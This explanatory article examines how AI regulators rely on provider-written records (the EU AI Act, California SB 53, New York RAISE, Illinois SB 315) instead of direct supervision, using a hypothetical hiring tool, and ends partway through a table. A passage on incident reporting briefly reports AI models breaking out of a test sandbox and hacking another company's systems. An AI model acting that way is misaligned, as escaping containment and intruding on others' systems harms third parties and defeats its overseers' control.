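# Documentation and audit records in place of direct supervision of AI providers

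## What it means to oversee AI through records

Documentation-based oversight is regulation in which an authority learns about a company mainly from records that the company makes and keeps. For artificial intelligence (AI), these records describe how a system works, what harm it might do, how it behaved in use and what went wrong. The duty to keep them usually falls on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system or model or puts it on the market. A business that only uses the system is called a deployer. The alternative is direct supervision, in which the authority's own staff examine the provider, with power to obtain information and discretion to act on it. AI laws rely heavily on records, partly because few authorities have enough staff to examine providers extensively. Whether records can replace examination is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what the records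 are expected to do.

A single law can combine documentation-based oversight with direct supervision. The European Union's AI Act puts the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models, such as those that underlie chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence. The office can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are insufficient, or if a panel of independent experts raises an alert about serious risks, it can evaluate the model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to fix the model or take it off the market. Under this design, oversight relies on documentation until the evaluation, which is roughly where direct supervision begins.

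Under the Act, an evaluation could include access to a model through an API (the interface through which outside software sends queries to it) and access to its source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, notes that draft rules for these evaluations would add the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The institute argues for this access on the grounds that outside queries cannot detect some serious risks. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff.

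In AI policy, "oversight" often refers instead to a person watching an AI system at work. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) tries to clarify the term by reserving "control" for measures that prevent a failure, before or during operation, and "oversight" for policy and for review after the event. The paper is about systems rather than companies, but part of the distinction also applies to providers, because a regulator who works from records observes the provider indirectly and often late.

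### A hiring tool, from the file and from the inside

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and employers interview everyone who scores above 70. An authority wants to know whether the software disadvantages women.

An official who works from records asks for the provider's file. It contains a description of the training data (past hiring decisions at forty employers), a list of possible harms that includes sex discrimination, and the result of a test on 10,000 old applications. In the test, 30% of the men passed (1,500 of 5,000) and 27% of the women (1,350 of 5,000), so women passed at 0.9 times the rate of men. The provider judged the gap acceptable and wrote down its reasons. The official can check the arithmetic, confirm that the test covers the version now on sale, and decide whether the reasons are sound. If nothing looks wrong, the official has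 no reason in the file to investigate further.

An official who examines the provider directly can start from the running system. She checks last month's real applications and finds that 30% of the men and 21% of the women passed, a ratio of 0.7. She then adds an eighteen-month career break to one application, changes nothing else, and finds that the score drops by fifteen points. In an interview, an engineer explains that the team left applications with gaps in their dates out of the test because the data preparation software could not read them. The provider ran the test honestly but on the wrong set of people, and the file did not mention the missing applications because nobody at the company thought they mattered.

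Records have some advantages over a visit. A visiting examiner sees the tool only as it is that week. If the provider replaced the model in March, old records are the only practical way to find out how the February version treated an applicant who has now complained. Once the engineers who made a design choice have left, records may also be the only remaining account of their reasons. And the examiner needed the file to know which test to repeat and whom to interview. Direct supervision nearly always uses records. It differs from oversight through records alone because the official can investigate beyond them, which takes much more staff time.

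### The kinds of record

Five kinds of document do most of the work in AI regulation.

| Record | Who writes it | When | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: an account of the harms a system could cause, how likely they are and what the provider does about them | The provider's staff, sometimes the deployer's | Before release, with updates after large changes | Which harms the provider foresaw, and what it decided to do |
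| Technical documentation: the file on a system's design, training, testing and later changes | The provider's engineers | During development and with each new version | Whether the tests support the provider's claims, and which version was in use on a given day |
| Decision log: a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and human interventions | Usually the system itself, automatically | During use | What the system did in a particular case |
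| Audit report: an auditor's findings on a stated set of claims | An auditor, often one whom the provider pays | Before release or at intervals | Whether the claims held up when somebody else tested them |
| Incident report: an account of a harm or a near miss | The provider or the deployer | After the event | What went wrong, as far as the writer knows, and what has changed since |

The five kinds of record deserve different degrees of trust. Risk assessments, incident reports from the provider, and most technical documentation are self-reports, meaning statements about compliance or risk by the party whose compliance is in question. A decision log is closer to a measurement because no employee writes the entries, but the provider still chooses what the system logs and, within the law, how long to keep it. In the hiring example, the log would have to include the applications as well as the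 scores for anyone to find the effect of the career break. Only the audit report can come from outside the provider, though a company's own compliance department can also produce what it calls an audit. An independent audit is an examination by a party that is neither the provider nor the regulator.

A risk assessment written before release is a forecast, and a regulator can do little to test it when it arrives. It becomes more useful later because it shows what the provider knew and when. If the hiring company listed career breaks as a possible source of bias in January but ran no test for it, a reader in November can see both facts. Records from different sources are often most useful when compared, such as a forecast with a log or a provider's test with an auditor's. A mismatch between two records can give a regulator a lead even if each would have looked fine alone.

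Incident reports are limited by how an incident is defined. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A regulator would have strong reason to want to know about such a breach. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, according to a *New York Times* account summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. To learn of events that the reporting duty doesn't cover, an authority depends on the company's willingness to disclose them or on a whistleblower.

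### Three claims about what records do

People who favour record-keeping duties make claims of quite different strength for them, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for another.

The most ambitious claim is that records can replace supervision, so that an authority that receives good records does not need to carry out its own examination. This is true only if the records are complete and accurate, someone at the authority reads them with understanding, and the provider's own tests can reveal the problem. The file on the hiring tool was truthful and an official read it carefully, but oversight still failed because the provider's test could not have detected the effect of career breaks.

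More modestly, records can help a regulator decide which providers to examine. An authority that holds two hundred files but can carry out only ten examinations can choose the ten providers whose files show missing tests, unexplained changes or a run of incidents. A file can be wrong in places and still be useful for this. The method fails when the quality of the paperwork is unrelated to the safety of the product, because a careless provider with a skilful compliance writer then drops to the bottom of the list. Christoph warns of something close to this in the EU, where enforcement could produce paperwork that "satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information". The method is also of little use to an authority that has no staff to carry out examinations.

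The third claim is that after harm occurs, records let investigators, courts and injured people reconstruct what happened, even if nobody had opened the records before. The authority's staff have almost nothing to do until something goes wrong. But the provider must make the records at the time, keep them long enough and have no easy way to alter them afterwards, and the people who read them must be able to interpret them. Manheim and Homewood point out that reviewing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers miss mistakes, sometimes because they lack the understanding needed for a given type of failure. For example, a log entry with a score of 64 proves that the hiring tool turned an applicant down but doesn't explain why the applicant got that score.

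Records can help people reconstruct what went wrong, but this is weak evidence that they can replace direct supervision. Flight recorders have helped investigators explain many air crashes, and aviation authorities still send inspectors to airlines. Similarly, a good log from the hiring tool might help the women it rejected win compensation, but only months after they lost the interviews.

### How many people there are to look

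For a government short of staff, the most important claim is that records can replace examiners, because no other claim would let it do without them. The shortage is clearest in Brussels. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, by Stan's count. It oversees every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, from OpenAI to China's DeepSeek.

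Other counts differ, mostly because they cover different groups of staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a reply to the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff and its AI safety unit over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027. McNeil gives a figure of 38 staff and describes them as an addition to the office, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports that the unit already exists. On any of these counts, around forty people specialise in the riskiest models.

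Critics want about four times as many staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number by the same year, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary for businesses. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes an open letter urging Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to make full use of the Commission's powers over the models that pose the largest risks. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the signatories.

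The AI Founders commentary also argues that, with 36 officials, enforcement will be selective and follow complaints, so a company should worry about being reported and hardly at all about a random audit. That is one site's reading, though a plausible one. The office's first moves also fit a small staff. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal information requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. These requests demand documents or answers, with penalties for false or incomplete replies. The office can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, drawing on a panel of 60 independent experts that the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

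The UK's AI Safety Institute had more staff than the EU's AI Office, though the comparison is old and imperfect. Some months before August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 people in the AI Office, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act, against more than 150 at the institute. The institute tests advanced models and is not a regulator, so its size is more useful for judging what a government can recruit than for judging enforcement. Money was part of the difference. The institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also reports that at least two of the office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

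The Brussels unit will never review most AI systems. If the company that made the hiring tool built it on another company's model, the toolmaker would normally answer to a national authority. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), these authorities check systems once they are on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A separate authority for financial institutions may oversee a bank's credit model. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives national authorities another year to recruit staff.

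People disagree about what to do about the shortage. Some think providers' own records are enough, as long as the law specifies what they must contain and punishes false ones. Others accept the records only after an independent auditor has checked them. A third group thinks only direct supervision is enough, and that governments have to hire the staff for it.

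## What AI laws make providers record and report

The EU's AI Act sets separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems, such as the hiring tool, and for general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Under all these rules, providers write about their own risks. The rules differ in who receives the documents, whether any official has to read them, and the penalties for false statements.

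### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act treats a system as high-risk when its use could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples: software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, exam scoring, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery.

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, a provider must write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk AI system on the market, and must keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe the system's purpose, how the provider designed and trained it, and where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned them. It must also cover the tests and their results, the human oversight the system needs, the provider's risk management, later changes, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. Providers must separately build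 in automatic logging. Small companies can use a simplified form, and in 2026 the EU extended lighter documentation to somewhat larger firms, according to the law firm Cooley.

A full Annex IV file on the hiring tool would have come closer to revealing its fault. The provider would have had to state the main characteristics of the test data, and an attentive reader might have noticed that no application in the test had a gap in its dates. But the provider decides which characteristics to treat as main, and the company's engineers did not think gaps mattered, so the file might not have mentioned them.

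For most of the listed uses, including hiring, Article 43 lets providers certify themselves. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management and its file against the legal requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and enters the system in an EU database. (New York City, by contrast, already requires an outside bias audit of hiring tools.) Outside certifiers mainly assess biometric systems, for which they are required unless the provider has followed official standards, and products such as medical devices, which often need outside certification anyway.

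The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but no official has to read it. A national authority can demand the file, and Article 74 also gives the authority access to the training and test data. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and the documents, data and tests have not been enough.

Under Article 99, a provider that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the main duties, the maximum rises to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies in each case. A small hiring company with a turnover of €40 million would therefore face at most €400,000 for a misleading answer and €1.2 million for selling a system that fails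 the requirements. An authority could in principle impose both fines, but hiding a breach would add only a modest penalty to the one the provider already risks.

Providers can also decide for themselves that a system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the member states refused and kept a simplified version. Without registration, an authority would often not know that a provider had exempted a system, and so would have no cause to ask for the written reasons.

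Providers do not have to do most of this yet. The European Union postponed the main rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it published in July 2026, nine days before they would have taken effect. The rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

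Even then, many older systems will be exempt. According to Cooley, a provider can keep selling a system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully put the same type and model on the market before the deadline and doesn't materially change the design. If the hiring company launched its tool in November 2027 and never redesigned it, it might never have to produce an Annex IV file. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

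The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Standards should give providers and officials a shared idea of what counts as an adequate test. Until they exist, each provider largely chooses its own measure of accuracy or bias, and officials who read the file have no agreed way to judge that choice.

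### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give different information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models have fewer of these duties.

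Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Finally, it must secure the model and its physical infrastructure, document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office.

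Providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk at around the time of its release. This is an important exception, because regulators usually receive detailed safety documents only when they ask for them. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model.

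Article 91, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it receives is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without having to show that the documents are insufficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, before either kind of evaluation.

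A file that looks complete can therefore keep examiners out, at least when compliance is the only ground for an evaluation. If the provider tested the wrong thing but documented it well, officials may judge its answer sufficient. The systemic-risk route avoids this problem, but it covers only the most capable models.

Orrick (2024), a law firm, notes that model providers face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under Article 101, these fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the maximum for a misleading reply about a high-risk system. The same limit applies to breaking the underlying duties or refusing access for an evaluation, so a model provider cannot lower its maximum fine by concealing a breach.

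The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions in areas such as policing and finance. The procedure for such cases was still a draft in November 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk and Andrš asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. These third parties are important to an authority that works from records, because a former employee or a customer may be the only person able to tell it that a record is wrong.

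### The first information requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the letters of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

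Commissioner Virkkunen described the Commission's safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI could steal a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies or say how many had received the questions. She said they included some providers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out others because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

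The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were sparse or missing.

This is a simple example of a regulator using records to decide where to look. An official in Brussels can find a missing summary in a few minutes, without access to the company. Checking whether a published summary is true would take far more work, and a company that published a false one would not have drawn attention this way. On the security questions, officials can judge whether a company's description of its defences makes sense, but they would need a test or a visit to learn whether the defences work.

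If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and according to Euractiv the provider risks a fine for silence only if it doesn't answer that one either. But a provider can be punished for a misleading answer to the first request, so one that is unsure of its facts has some reason to wait for the second. As of early December 2026, no results of the requests appear to be public. The office has shown that it is willing to ask, but outsiders can't yet judge the quality of the answers.

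Providers have a duty to send incident reports to the office without being asked, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. It depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test may not clearly cause any of these. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public software repository. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty.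 If that is right, even a company that intends to comply might not send a report the office would want.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

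The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. In the framework, the developer must explain how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who inside the company is responsible, how it protects its models, and how it handles risks from its internal use of them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

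Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years.

Developers send other records to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must review the developers' incident reports, but the law does not require any official to read the published frameworks or transparency reports. It also gives the state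 no right to inspect a model or a company.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can sue, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% limit would come to $300 million. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size.

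Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It thinks the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and will probably catch only fairly egregious cases. The group also points out that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers because it thinks them unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new version.

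Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly criticises California for neither requiring audits nor setting up a dedicated regulator. It scores the law against principles that favour provisions from an earlier bill, which the governor had vetoed. The low scores partly reflect that choice of principles, but both gaps are clear from the law itself.

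*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify their claims. Some of the writers now have a stake in the arrangement, as one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

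The two accounts are closer than they look, since Ziosi and colleagues also write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the law mostly provides ways to bring problems to light. Employees can report dangers without retaliation, members of the public can report incidents, and the attorney general can go to court. These measures can expose a false record if someone knows it is false and is willing to speak, but they would not catch an error that nobody at the company has noticed, like the one in the hiring tool's test.

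SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A California bill from December 2026 takes up audits again.

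### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The original bill required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026, and it was due to take effect in January 2027.

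The remaining requirements are close to California's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a published safety framework, a transparency report before each new or substantially modified model, and a duty to publish and justify changes to the framework within 30 days. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives the state earlier warning, but the reports will usually contain less about the cause.

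New York also creates an office to oversee frontier developers within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The records therefore have a named recipient that works mainly on AI, while California has no such recipient. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The state's House passed it 110 to 0. Its definitions and structure closely follow those of the other two laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but it also requires the annual independent audit that California and New York dropped.

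*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that the Illinois law requires. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

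Illinois developers write their own frameworks, and the auditor checks whether they have done what the law and those frameworks require, not whether the model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. But an outsider would at least find out whether the tests a company describes took place, which addresses the complaint that nobody checks. The first audits are more than a year away, so it isn't yet clear how strict they will be or how much the auditors will see.

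Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement with the emergency management agency identifying the company and its contacts. The agency can charge them fees to cover its costs, which could help with the shortage of staff. Violations, including failure to publish or send a compliant document, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. A knowingly false document would presumably count as noncompliant.

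The public will see less than the agency does. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law exempts some of the information from freedom-of-information requests and gives injured people no right of their own to sue under it. If officials do not read a confidential risk summary, probably no one outside the company will. The agency must still publish annual reports.

### What reaches the authority, and when

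| Rules | Dates | What reaches the authority without a request | What the provider keeps or publishes | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027; AI in regulated products from August 2028 | Database entry; serious incident reports | Technical documentation | €15 million or 3% of turnover; €7.5 million or 1% for a misleading reply |
| EU, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notice of systemic risk; serious incident reports; safety reports from companies that signed the code | Technical documentation; public summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
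| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Safety framework; transparency reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports | Safety framework; transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Company details; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks; audit reports | Safety framework; transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million |

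All of these rules start with documents that the provider writes itself. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators seem to have agreed. CSIS finds that laws and voluntary codes in the US and abroad have converged on four measures, which do not include approval by a regulator: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment, and steps to reduce the risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to verification, but the developer still hires the auditor and writes the documents that the auditor checks.

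None of these laws requires an official to read a provider's risk assessment before the product goes on sale. An authority with enough staff can read earlier the summaries, audit reports and model reports that providers send without being asked. Otherwise, officials usually open a provider's documents because they have decided to request them or something has gone wrong. They need some reason to pick that provider if the request is to be useful, and they mostly rely on providers to recognise and report incidents. In the case of the hiring tool, an official might first open the file only after a rejected applicant complained, perhaps years after the provider wrote it.

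## The case for relying on providers' own records

People who favour relying on providers' records argue that even if officials open a provider's file only after someone complains, the duty to write it has most of its effect before anyone reads it. A company that has to list what could go wrong must first look for it, and it knows better than any official where to look. The authority must then make sure that companies do look, and punish those that lie about what they found.

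Scholars of regulation call this approach management-based regulation. It requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks, and to document this work, without prescribing the measures. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish it from two more familiar kinds of rule. A technology-based rule specifies which filter a factory must put on its chimney, and a performance-based rule limits what the chimney may emit. A management-based rule applies earlier, while the factory is still planning. Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), an American food safety system from the late 1990s, a meat processor chooses its own equipment but must review each step of its production, identify the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, set its own limit for each point, and record whether it kept to that limit.

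### What companies know

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between these rules depends mostly on what officials can easily find out. If officials can measure the harm, they should limit it and let firms decide how to comply. If firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly, officials can find a good method and require every firm to use it. When the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ, both kinds of rule work badly, and the firms' own knowledge is most valuable. Fruit juice plants, for example, differ enough to cause problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two processors have the same ingredients, techniques and buildings, even when they make comparable juice.

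AI products vary far more than juice plants do. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out that AI includes cancer detectors, film recommendations, self-driving cars and chatbots. They add that a general-purpose model can serve any number of uses and that developers keep changing their models. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which are useful only if somebody knows where the road will run. They prefer a leash, which leaves room to explore but needs a person holding the other end.

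A ban on using race as a variable is one of their examples of a fixed rule that fails. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could prevent its developer from finding out. The EU's experience also supports their view, since it had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late.

The argument for management-based rules is weaker for narrow products than for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted brake should pass the same test as any other brake. The hiring tool is more like a brake than a chatbot, because an authority can count how many men and women pass and could limit the gap between them. Many uses that the EU treats as high-risk, such as scoring exams or credit applications, also involve single-purpose tools.

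### Why a duty to plan makes firms look

Companies already have some reason to avoid harm, since a food company that makes its customers ill will not last long. But looking for hazards costs money, and a firm may not look if it expects to gain too little. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, knowing only the average amount it can expect to gain or lose by carrying out the plan, E(M). If it plans, it learns the actual amount, M, and decides whether to go ahead. Without regulation, it plans only if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan only if M is above zero.

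Suppose a firm thinks a study of its operations has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to it, and would otherwise reveal nothing. The expected benefit of the study, E(M), is then $100,000. If the study costs $150,000, the firm will not pay for it, and any improvement will go undiscovered. A law can change this decision by imposing expected penalties of more than $50,000 for skipping the study. If the study then finds the improvement, the firm will make it without being required to, because it is profitable.

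The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is based on this reasoning. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse where the chemicals go and plan how to use less, but it doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

A duty to plan is not enough when the remedy would cost the firm more than it gains, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case. The law then also has to punish firms for not carrying out their plans, but this gives them a reason to avoid planning. If the study in the example also had a 10% chance of revealing a danger that the authority would make the firm fix for $2 million, E(M) would fall from $100,000 to minus $100,000, and the firm would turn down even a free study. An AI developer is in a similar position if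 it suspects that its model can do something dangerous and knows that confirming this would delay the release. The law therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to look for dangers, and officials must be able to tell a real search from a token one.

John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version of the idea, called enforced self-regulation, in 1982 and developed it with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the government checks that they do it properly. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firms to find cheaper and more effective measures, and to comply more willingly because managers tend to regard their own company's rules as reasonable.

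California's SB 53 holds large developers to the safety frameworks they write, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve them. Approval would make it harder for a company to promise very little, but it would also take a lot of staff time. Canada required fish processors to have their safety plans approved in advance, while the FDA, which Coglianese and Lazer call "resource-starved", looked at plans only afterwards.

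### When a firm has reason to report itself

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 why a firm may report a breach it has already committed. Suppose a breach carries a fine of $300 million and the authority catches 5% of offenders. A firm that stays silent faces an expected cost of $15 million. If the law lets firms that confess pay $14 million instead, confessing is cheaper. A firm deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about the same, so the rule deters it almost as well as before.

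The more offenders report themselves, the more money the authority saves, because it doesn't have to investigate them. If 100 firms out of 1,000 have broken the rule, the authority must investigate 50 firms at random to keep the chance of detection at 5%. If all 100 offenders report, it needs to investigate only 45 of the remaining 900. Reporting also replaces a small risk of a ruinous fine with a certain but moderate one, which many firms would prefer.

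But the authority has to keep investigating, because firms accept the $14 million only when they face a 5% chance of paying $300 million. If the chance fell to 1%, staying silent would cost them $3 million on average, and none would confess. A firm also can't confess unless it knows it has broken the rule, and the hiring company didn't know. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act requires an authority setting a fine to consider whether the company reported the breach itself, but the Act doesn't specify a discount that a company could count on.

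### When a false record pays

A firm can also lie in its records. If it cares only about money, a false record pays when:

gain > chance of detection × fine

The table applies this condition to an imaginary developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion. All the inputs are assumptions. The developer gains $10 million by using a false safety record to launch early, and the authority has a 5% chance of finding out. If it does, it imposes the maximum fine, but the developer keeps its gain and loses nothing else. The three fines correspond to California's limit for one violation, the EU's limit for misleading an authority about a high-risk system, and the EU's limit for providers of general-purpose models.

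| Fine | Expected cost at a 5% chance of detection | Does a $10 million gain exceed it? | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
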